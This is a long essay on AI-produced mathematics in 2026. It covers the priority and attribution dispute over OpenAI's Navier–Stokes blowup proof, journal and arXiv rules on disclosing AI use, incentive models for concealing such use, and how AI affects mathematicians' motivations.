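Attribution means naming the people and earlier work whose ideas a result depends on. A person who writes a proof can usually remember where the main ideas came from. An AI model has learned from much of the published literature but keeps no record of which ideas came from which paper, so it can combine two published ideas and cite neither. According to the University of Edinburgh, one question behind the Leiden Declaration was how to tell whether an AI proof is new or just a clever reformulation. A model may also have learned from its users' unpublished work, which a literature search would not find. Both problems came up in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

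### Where the strategy came from

The proof shows a blowup, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found one for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, inside a cylinder. They simulated it on a computer and then proved that the errors were too small to matter. Similar methods came to dominate the field, according to Quanta Magazine, but Luis Martínez-Zoroa did without computers in his 2021 dissertation. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, who jokes that he has Martínez-Zoroa instead of AI, developed the approach into a research program.

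Tao (2026) summarizes their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equation of motion is N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force. The strategy starts with a gentle flow that solves the equation for some force, then adds a much finer ripple, chosen so that the new flow needs only a tiny extra force. It repeats this step forever with finer and finer ripples. If the ripples are large enough and the extra forces small enough, the flow blows up while the force stays smooth.

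The hard part is keeping the force smooth, meaning it can be differentiated any number of times. Differentiating a ripple multiplies its size by roughly its frequency. Suppose the nth extra force has frequency 10^n and size 10^(−3n). As n increases, its second derivative shrinks, with size about 10^(−n), but its fourth grows without limit, with size about 10^n, so the total force is not smooth. If the sizes are 10^(−n²) instead, the mth derivative has size about 10^(mn − n²), which eventually shrinks very fast for every m, so the total force is smooth.

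By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI models, found a variant of the method that gave a smooth force. Tao thought it would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

Nobody seriously disputes that Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba started this line of work. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two the heroes of the story. OpenAI's paper also cites them and Fan Zheng for a closely related strategy, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). The dispute is about the last step, from a rough force to a smooth one.

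### What OpenAI knew

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for about a year, using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The two sides' accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler proof |
| 22 August | Lean accepts it |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumor that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
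| 5 September | The agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and talks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, and Buckmaster describes the dispute |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

OpenAI says it realized only later that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had seen "rumors on the internet". In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) writes that he could find no such rumor online from 1 September, and that the earliest he found was from 4 September. He also reports a rumor that the news reached OpenAI through Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic, possibly with some information about the methods.

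The content of the rumor matters a great deal. If OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem, it would have had a reason to try, but if it had heard that two people were close to a blowup with a smooth force, it would also have known which version of the problem to attack and whose papers to read.

Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else trying the forced version. OpenAI says it gave every version to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. This was a good deal of guidance, though Buckmaster says OpenAI had first told him that the model "had simply been given the problem statement".

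The shared method is only weak evidence of a leak. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the strategy in the same published papers that Buckmaster and Alpöge used. A peculiar choice or a mistake that appears in both proofs but in no published source would be stronger evidence. Buckmaster could not point to one, because he had not seen OpenAI's proof when he wrote his statement.

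OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly". Its researcher Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

### The offers of shared credit

OpenAI says it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognize their priority. Buckmaster describes two proposals. In one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He says Bubeck wanted Alpöge off the paper because Alpöge works for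 Anthropic. Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public.

Bubeck has confirmed part of this. According to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, he replied that he "could not consider Levent to be an independent academic" once he learned that the pair had used Anthropic's models. He also apologized for his question, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words" that conveyed the opposite of what he meant. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and that neither employer was officially involved.

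A person's employer is a bad reason to leave him off a paper. But by ordinary standards neither man should have been listed as an author, since nobody has shown that either contributed directly to OpenAI's proof. The second proposal would have put only Buckmaster's name on a proof he had never seen.

### Drafts typed into a company's tool

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex. An OpenAI employee could have read them there, the agents could have retrieved them, or the company could have trained a model on them. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication, and says they accessed "no specific user data" to solve the problem.

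OpenAI's statements about training changed within two days. On 8 September it said that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. De-identified data no longer shows whose it was, but it can still contain a mathematician's ideas, which are the valuable part. The following evening the company told *The New York Times* that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected its system "in any way, including training". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both statements.

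Those two months include the August breakthrough, so if the later statement is true, it answers the most serious worry. It does not cover any prompts Alpöge wrote or the earlier months of the project. Outsiders cannot check the statement because they cannot see the training data.

According to Axios, OpenAI does not train on what its enterprise customers type by default, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Users who allow training do not give up the right to be cited. Mathematicians cite ideas they heard in conversation, even though the people who shared them signed no contract.

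A second complaint is harder to assess. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, passes on a report that Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe OpenAI's model learned from their ChatGPT discussions. They had discussed Gromov's question of whether finite permutations can approximate every group, which one of OpenAI's ten August results answered. Torres suggests that the two cases form a pattern, but it is too early to say so because nobody has confirmed either allegation.

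These complaints would matter less if OpenAI only sold tools. In August, it said it was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models while testing its own models on open research problems. Researchers who use its models may therefore be competing with OpenAI.

### What a rumor is worth

The rumor of 1 September was false, as nobody outside OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes, but it prompted the project. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, estimates that all the text OpenAI's agents produced would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of that, or roughly $6.5 million.

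Suppose a company values the publicity from a solution at $60 million. If it thinks an attempt has a 2% chance of success, the expected gain is $1.2 million, so an attempt that costs $6.5 million is not worth making. If a rumor raises its estimate to 20%, the expected gain is $12 million, and the company has a good reason to try even though it has learned no mathematics.

Someone who hears that a theorem is provable and then proves it without using the other person's ideas has still made an independent discovery. But judging that a famous problem is ready to be solved is part of the achievement. Buckmaster and Alpöge made that judgment a year earlier, at their own risk, while OpenAI made it partly because it thought someone else had succeeded.

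Such disputes are older than AI. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor recalls someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. That researcher soon posted a similar result, and there was little anyone could do about it. Computing power now lets a rival act on a hint much faster. A human would probably have needed months to turn a hint about Navier–Stokes into a proof, but OpenAI's agents finished within five days of the rumor.

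This pressures people to publish early or keep quiet. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted weeks to make their papers readable but released them immediately, and Buckmaster apologized that the Euler paper was "AI slop". Tao warned that even a rumor can now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten" a project, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had the same kind of advantage over Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Another commenter on Woit's post thought Buckmaster should have worked with them instead of "outgunning them" with language models. Buckmaster did at least credit them generously, and he worked from their published papers. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta, "but I'm very happy for him."

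### A different ancestry in November

The unforced Navier–Stokes proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge released on 20 November starts from a computer-built approximation, so its method looks closer to Hou and Luo's than to the infinite series of ripples. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa therefore probably shouldn't be credited with the strategy behind both Navier–Stokes proofs.

On the same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of blowup for the unforced Euler equations. Tao describes their proof as human-readable and lists it as the best digested of that day's results, though OpenAI had already announced its own proof in September. None of this is evidence about what OpenAI's model had access to at the time.

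### Calls for disclosure

The European Mathematical Society responded to the forced proof within two days. It called the announcement a milestone and joined in "admiration and celebration", but stressed that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum". It also objected that mathematicians had no access to the model. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, criticizes the proof's title page for listing "OPENAI" as the only author, because this hides who thought of the strategy.

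Woit wants mathematicians to borrow a rule from experimental science and, when they use AI agents to get a result, also publish a detailed account of how they used them, including the prompts, their dates and the training data. This would help to settle who got a result first, let others learn the methods, and distinguish results that took human insight from those that took a single prompt.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that a formal proof is already easier to check than most research, and that nobody asks mathematicians to document the moment an idea came to them. Woit replied that he was not asking for reproducibility. A company can also save its agents' messages automatically, which is impossible with a mathematician's thoughts. Another reader doubted that AI companies would comply, since mathematicians have so little power over them. A third complained that Alpöge had not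 published his prompts either; if so, the rule should apply to him too.

### The Advisory Group

After the Fields medalists' declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil, Nikhil Srivastava and Edward Witten, and the group says they are unpaid. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large batch of results. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September.

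In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) admits that the companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. He joined partly because the companies had been publishing major results with "abject levels of scholarship", and he thought mathematicians could hardly complain if they refused to say how to do better. A reader replied that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet normal standards if they had cared.

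The group received more than 600 replies to a survey and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. Since they were doing so anyway, it then asks them to:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if the model found them independently
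- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- explain how they came to use AI on each problem, and, for a large release, how many comparable problems the model failed to solve
- pay for work on understanding the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

Nobody can tell from outside whether a model learned an idea from its first published source or rediscovered it. The citation rule avoids this question by requiring the model to cite that source in either case. The rule cannot protect unpublished drafts, because a literature search won't find them. If the third recommendation had been in force in early September, OpenAI would have had to describe the rumor in some detail.

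OpenAI released its collection of 722 papers a week later. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called this "a demonstration of power" and accused the company of ignoring the group's central premise. The accusation is only partly fair. The group asked companies to stop the testing, but it also wanted them to release any significant results as soon as possible, and OpenAI had many of these results before the advice appeared. Judging by Calegari's complaint about the writing, though, the collection fell short of the friendly introductions and standard terminology the group had asked for.

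### Records that could settle a dispute

Prompts and summaries of reasoning would answer some of the open questions about Navier–Stokes, but not the ones about the rumor or the training data. Those need other records:

| Question | Useful record | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rumor say? | Staff messages from 1 September onward | People may have talked by phone |
| How did the agents reach the method? | All prompts with their times, and every page the agents opened | The agents sent 2.7 million messages about this problem |
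| Did anyone open the drafts? | Access logs for the two men's accounts | OpenAI keeps the logs |
| Did a model train on them? | A search of the training data for distinctive passages | A match would not show that the passage helped |

OpenAI could not publish most of this without exposing other users' data, but an auditor acceptable to both sides could inspect it in private. If the drafts were in the training data, the cleanest test of their effect would be to retrain the model without them, which would be extremely expensive. A cheaper test would be to give the same problem and the same computing power to a model whose training data ended before 15 August. If that model solved the problem, it would show that the August breakthrough was not needed, but a failure would prove little because an older model might just be weaker.

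Mathematicians can also protect their claim to a result in advance. In the 17th century Galileo and Robert Hooke published discoveries as anagrams, which they could unscramble later to prove they had been first. The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same code. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted a hash of their Euler proof on 22 August, ideally without naming the problem, they could have spent September improving the paper and still shown when they had the argument.

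## What it costs to admit that AI was used

OpenAI can search its agents' logs, but when a mathematician asks a chatbot for an idea, usually nobody else sees the conversation. Readers have to rely on her to mention it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva, whose paper on Banach spaces is open about ChatGPT's part in the proofs, write that if AI-assisted results earn less credit and hidden AI use is hard to detect, authors who admit to using AI do worse than authors who conceal it. Tao says that covert use by authors who fear their peers' criticism is a scenario "to be avoided at all costs".

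Tao discloses in his essay that he used AI to search the literature, make diagrams and complete text. Admitting this does him little harm. The Acuavivas worry more about researchers early in their careers, who have few results and could miss out on a job or fellowship if one of those results counts for less because AI was used.

### How likely discovery is

Experiments have found that people trust someone less after learning that she used AI, though nobody has measured this among mathematicians. RheumNow, a medical news site, reports that some medical authors have not disclosed AI use because they expected biased editorial reviews or were unfamiliar with such disclosures.

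The best figures on concealment also come from medicine. The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector on 7,177 manuscripts submitted to its journals in the first half of 2024. The detector flagged AI-generated text in 36% of the abstracts, but only 9% of authors disclosed AI use when asked, according to Nair, writing for the editing company Enago. Even if every disclosure came from a flagged paper, three quarters of the flagged papers had no disclosure, though some of the flags may have been mistakes.

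Concealing AI use is even easier in mathematics, because these detectors look for AI-written prose. If a model suggests the key lemma and the author writes the proof in her own words, a detector has nothing to find. For the same reason, counting disclosures cannot show how many mathematicians use AI. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new preprint in two fields during one week in September and recording any statement about AI. He also wanted to write politely to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Doing so might persuade some people, but it would not expose anyone who lied.

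### A worked example

Suppose an author receives 10 units of credit for a theorem that people think she proved unaided, but only 4 if she discloses that AI did much of the work. If she conceals this and someone finds out, she loses 8. Let p be the chance of discovery. By concealing, she can expect

10(1 − p) − 8p = 10 − 18p.

A researcher who discloses her use of AI gets 4 units of credit. Concealing it has a higher expected value only if p, her chance of being caught, is below 1/3. Raising the credit for disclosed work to 7 would lower that threshold to 1/6. Raising the penalty for being caught from 8 to 26 would have the same effect.

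Neither change helps much if discovery is very unlikely. With a 2% chance of discovery, concealing is worth 9.64 units, so an author would gain by disclosing only if disclosed work earned almost full credit. Many mathematicians would tell the truth anyway, and the example leaves out the discomfort of lying to colleagues.

Hidden AI use also hurts authors who never used AI. If readers believe that half of all theorems presented as unaided involved AI, and they cannot tell which half, they might value each at 7, the average of 10 for an unaided theorem and 4 for an AI-assisted one. An author who really did work without AI then loses 3 units.

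The Acuavivas also point out that even honest researchers may keep their best ideas away from AI so that they can claim the results as their own. Suppose a mathematician has a 50% chance of proving her own conjecture unaided, while a model would certainly prove it. She can expect 5 units if she works alone and only 4 if she uses the model and says so. So she works alone, and half the time the conjecture goes unproved. If disclosed work earned 7 units, she would use the model.

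### What journals require

Most journals deal with concealment by requiring authors to declare their use of AI. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* now require a declaration with every manuscript. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, authors should describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for the paper's correctness and citations.

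The Annals of Mathematics has a separate statement on computer-assisted proofs, which accompanies its *Editorial Board* list. The editors will consider such proofs for "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, in the usual way. They may not check the computer's part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors in it. This process suits the proof of the Kepler conjecture but is hard to apply to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. AI agents assembled the strategy of that proof as well as the details, so it has no separate human part that reduces the problem to a computation.

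The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* policy, updated in November 2025, requires authors to declare any use of AI to generate ideas, calculate, construct or check proofs, or improve the language. They must name the tool and explain what it did. The editor and the society decide whether that use was acceptable. Referees commit misconduct if they upload a manuscript to an AI tool. They may use one to polish a report they have already written if they disclose it.

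The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts a statement that the Committee on Publication Ethics issued in February 2023. Under that statement, authors must disclose AI used in writing, in making images, or in collecting and analyzing data, but the list does not include using AI to find ideas or proofs. This is a serious gap for a mathematics journal, because a mathematician who took her main idea from a model but wrote every word herself could claim to have followed the letter of the statement.

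Other publishers have similar rules. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* compares 49 policies from publishers, societies and journals across many subjects. Of these, 44 require authors to disclose AI use. Forty-five rule out listing an AI as an author, and none of the other four allows it.

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urgently calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements of AI use. He begins the essay by disclosing that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, to recall words when he remembered only their meanings, and to help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. The *Annals* rule is better than a general request for openness because it calls for this kind of detail about the mathematics.

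A compulsory declaration takes an honest author a few minutes, and she may lose some credit by making it. For a dishonest author, it mainly means that she has to make a false statement instead of staying silent. That may deter some people, and it makes punishment easier to justify. Nair reports that in August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retracting a paper. But requiring a declaration doesn't make a lie easier to detect.

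### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Most mathematicians post their preprints on arXiv, a public server whose volunteer moderators screen papers without refereeing them. Authors must report any significant use of generative AI. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time.

The limit is a response to rapid growth:

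| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026, just before the limit | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month with it | 42,152 |

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and says that September's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, which delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Gault (2026) quotes his statement and reports arXiv's earlier measures: in January arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI "slop".

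The record total for October reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) does not show that the limit failed. October is a day longer than September, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%, whereas monthly submissions had grown by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years. One month is too short to tell whether the limit caused the slowdown.

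The limit is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could then post ten papers a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science on arXiv to how much time its volunteers have, instead of to how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count toward the monthly limit of two. These are real drawbacks for a careful researcher who works quickly with AI, though the volunteers' time would be limited even without the rule.

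The limit applies only to the number of papers. It forces someone who writes three papers by hand in October to hold one back, but doesn't affect someone who conceals a model's proof in a single paper. The declarations that journals and arXiv require are meant to ensure honesty, and do little to reduce the number of papers.

### Refusing or separating AI papers

Goldberg thinks journals should not consider papers that credit generative AI with major contributions, because the journals are "at breaking point" and cannot referee so many. She would have proof assistants check correctness and journals concentrate on excellent exposition and high-level ideas.

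She admits that this would tempt authors to lie. In the worked example, if disclosed work gets no credit, an author does better by concealing AI use whenever the chance of discovery is below 10/18, or about 56%. The threshold was 33% before. Goldberg also wants smaller rewards for solving open problems. If an apparently unaided theorem were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 5/13, or about 38%, which is still above the original 33%. The refusal would also remove the wrong papers first. It would exclude the Acuavivas' paper because they explained where their proofs came from, while an identical paper with a false declaration would still reach a referee.

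Refused papers could still appear elsewhere. Goldberg proposes a special section of arXiv for AI-generated proofs, which would require a Lean proof with every submission. People could add commentary, clearer explanations or alternative proofs. More than half the papers in OpenAI's October collection would not have qualified because they came without Lean code. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) describes a website he built for a similar purpose, where mathematicians can openly discuss, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-produced results.

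A separate section for AI-produced work would save referees' time and warn readers. However, if hiring committees treated it as second-rate, authors would have another reason to hide the AI's part and send the paper to an ordinary journal. The section would work best for results that no individual wants to claim, such as a company's.

### Equal credit, or none for what AI can do

The Acuavivas propose judging theorems regardless of their origin, while still requiring researchers to disclose AI use. If work with disclosed AI use and unaided work both earn 10, researchers gain nothing by hiding AI use, even when it is almost impossible to detect.

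If theorems proved with and without AI earned equal credit, that credit would no longer show who can prove theorems unaided, which a committee choosing between two applicants has good reason to want to know. Equal treatment is easier to defend when an editor is deciding whether to publish a theorem, but committees count publications, so the editor's decision also affects the author's career.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite. It would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Authors would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. If a model could have done most of the work, the author would get 4 units whether or not she used one, so she would gain nothing by hiding her use of it.

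This is a clever way to remove the incentive, but it is hard on people who work without AI. A proof that took a mathematician three years could lose most of its value because a new model came out the week before she submitted it. Someone would also have to test what AI can reproduce, and the result might depend on the prompt and the number of attempts.

### Asking authors to explain the proof

Gamburd notes that publication once announced a result, identified its contributors and showed that they understood it, and nobody needed to separate these functions. According to AGMAI, authors have long been expected to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Tao's requirement that authors be able to give an expert talk would test whether they meet that expectation.

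Such a test would catch people who conceal AI use and don't understand the result, which no declaration can do, but it can't reveal where an idea came from. It would also take up experts' time, which is already in short supply. Tao suggests that journals could use AI to filter out submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, though he doesn't think it can replace human referees.

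A test would be most useful against a kind of fraud that other rules would miss. Paper mills are groups that write fake research papers and sell them to scientists. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) cites an estimate that these groups account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences, and warns that they could soon sell real theorems. They would use one program to generate meaningful questions in bulk and another to try to answer them, then turn the few successes into papers.

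A buyer could submit one such paper, well within arXiv's limit, and declare that she had not used AI. The theorem might be new and have a valid Lean proof. A referee who checked only the mathematics would have no reason to reject it, but the buyer would probably struggle to explain the proof at a blackboard.

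## Why do research that a machine could do

A mathematician who could get a proof from a model still has to decide whether to look for one herself. People do research because they are curious, enjoy the work, feel needed, hope to be first, like belonging to a community, or want to be paid. Until recently, all these reasons led people to the same activity, working on unsolved problems.

Suppose a model has already proved the conjecture a mathematician is working on, and she can open a file that explains the proof clearly. She can no longer be first, and nobody needs her proof. Curiosity about the answer is no longer a reason to do the research herself, because she can read it in the file. Pleasure, community and pay don't strictly require an unsolved problem, but AI can weaken these motives in other ways.

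### Wanting the answer

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured, roughly, that if a polynomial in many yes-or-no variables has low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, then at least one variable has a noticeable effect on it. They showed that the conjecture, if true, would rule out a large class of quantum speedups. An AI system proved it in November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that he "cared about the answer to this one" and jokes that people should listen to him more now that his prediction has turned out to be right.

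Dana Moshkovitz's reaction to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was more mixed. Aaronson says she could feel vindicated, because she had never doubted the conjecture when many colleagues did. But she found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and she still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural construction. The proof did not end her curiosity, which was partly about why the conjecture is true.

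In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Peter Scholze makes a similar complaint about the newer elliptic curves of record rank: "We didn’t learn anything really." A curve's rank measures how rich its rational solutions are. A record curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but the newer ones of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations.

### Being needed

A week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he did not expect to prove a theorem ever again "because I’m actually needed to prove it". If he did prove another, he wrote, it would be for enjoyment or edification.

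Jordan Ellenberg was more cheerful in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, which Understanding AI quotes. He compared mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball, because whenever computers took over some kind of research, mathematicians stopped calling it research and moved on to something harder. They can keep doing this only while some harder research remains that people can do and computers can't.

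Few mathematicians were strictly needed, since someone else would often have proved the same theorem eventually. A mathematician might have brought a proof forward by ten years, but if a model could prove the theorem next week, she brings it forward by only a week.

### The Fermat formalization

Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic announced that it had done so. When the company emailed him, he thought the sender was a crank. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, had set out only to test whether Claude could make progress. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude worked largely by itself and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

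He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it would be naive to conclude he has no work left. Claude did much more than he had planned on the proof itself, since he had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s. But he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and to write an interactive document that would let people explore the modern proof, whereas Claude had followed a 1995 account of the original one.

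Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so he learned almost nothing about it from the formalization. The formalization excites him because machines could now check the literature on the Langlands program, where he suspects that some arguments have gaps. Most of all, he wants number theorists to know which of their results are secure, and a faster machine helps them find out.

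Buzzard has more reason than most to be cheerful, because he is an established professor and was never racing to discover whether the theorem was true. He describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it on the first try, which made the student wonder what the point of it all was. Buzzard's own remaining tasks are also safe only as long as nobody gives them to a model. He guesses that Anthropic won't write the interactive document because it will consider its job done, but another company might.

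### Being first

Jacob Tsimerman, who loves being the first to solve a hard problem, wrote in May 2026 that if problem solving disappears, many people who enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving "might not want to do it anymore". According to Quanta Magazine, he expected AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and he had stopped taking graduate students because he worried that he would be preparing them for careers that might not exist.

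At the end of July, about a week after his Fields Medal was announced, Jacob Tsimerman said he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. His reason, as reported by Nichols (2026) in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, is that AI safety is the most important issue of our time and that the best place to work on it is inside a machine learning lab. Someone who believes that might leave even a field in which he could still be first, so Tsimerman isn't necessarily leaving because he can no longer win. He did retire from mathematics contests as a teenager, after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because there was nothing left to win. Weinreich describes the move to OpenAI as an academic leave, so Tsimerman may come back.

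### Practice as an end in itself

Following Thurston, Weinreich argues that mathematicians practice mathematics for its own sake. He compares them to athletes, whose job is "not quite to win" but to play their sport well. He also thinks people can't fully understand a proof without writing it up, and asks readers whether they better understand the papers they referee or the ones they write.

Most mathematicians would probably say that they best understand the proofs they have written themselves. This is a good reason to keep writing proofs, but only as a means to understanding, and a better way of teaching could make it unnecessary. Writing proofs is an end in itself only for people who would still want to do it if they could understand the mathematics as well without it. Some would, but it is hard to know how many, because nobody had to make that choice until 2026.

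In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggests that mathematicians should make the choice together. He thinks the value of mathematics "lives in human engagement rather than raw output", whether people do it for insight, sport or joy. He isn't embarrassed about changing the standard, and says nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold the same day someone invented alchemy. But although a profession can decide what to reward, someone who enjoyed being the first to know a thing will not get that feeling back just because a committee now values exposition.

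To enjoy the work, people also have to avoid looking up the machine's answer. Tasmin (2026), in *Mathematicians need to act*, expects that people with an oracle that could answer any question would understand less mathematics and talk about it less, which she calls a defect of human psychology. This seems plausible, since many people look up crossword answers they could have worked out. Looking up answers is worse for students, who have to struggle with problems to become good enough to enjoy them.

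### Company

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker says that many mathematicians value the mathematical community and the illumination that comes with proving something more than they value theorems. He quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who feels that doing research puts her in conversation with people from hundreds and thousands of years ago. She fears the conversation will become "machines talking to machines". She also says she wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs, even from her favorite band.

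Mathematicians could still talk to one another if a machine had all the answers, but they would need enough colleagues to talk to. Suppose a field has 100 people, and 20 of them leave because they cared mainly about being first. Another 30 want to stay only if at least 90 people do, so they leave too. The field shrinks to 50, even though the second group didn't mind the machine. So people who don't care about being first still have a reason to worry that those who do will leave.

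### Evidence beyond testimony

Surveys of scientists cover more ordinary careers than personal essays do, since people who publish essays about their feelings may be unusually upset or excited. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern asked biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts about all the job offers they had received. He compared offers made to the same person because the ablest scientists might get both more money and more freedom, which would hide any trade-off between the two. Firms that let their scientists take part in open research tended to offer lower salaries, which suggests that many scientists give up some pay to do such research. Tsimerman made a similar choice as a graduate student, when he tried quantitative finance and preferred the freedom of longer research projects.

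Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen found in *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010) that industrial scientists who cared more about intellectual challenge tended to produce more patents, and so did those who cared more about money. The study was done long before AI could do research, so it shows that these motives matter but not what happens to them when a machine can do the job.

In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Suqing Wu and colleagues report four online experiments in which 3,562 participants did short office tasks, such as writing an email or thinking of ideas. Only some had help from AI on the first task. People produced better work with AI, but they did no better on the next task when they did it alone. After switching to working alone, they felt more in control but less interested and more bored. In a summary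 for *Harvard Business Review*, the team reported that intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake, fell by an average of 11%, and boredom rose by 20%.

Random assignment makes it likely that the AI help caused the boredom. But writing an email for a few minutes is very different from working for years on a problem one has chosen, and the experiments measured feelings soon after people had stopped using AI. They can't show how it feels to work alone while knowing that a machine could do better. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same puzzle, telling half that a program has already solved it, and leaving them alone with the puzzle and some magazines. Edward Deci measured motivation in roughly this way in 1971, by timing how long students kept working on a puzzle when they were free to stop.

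### The study that MIT disavowed

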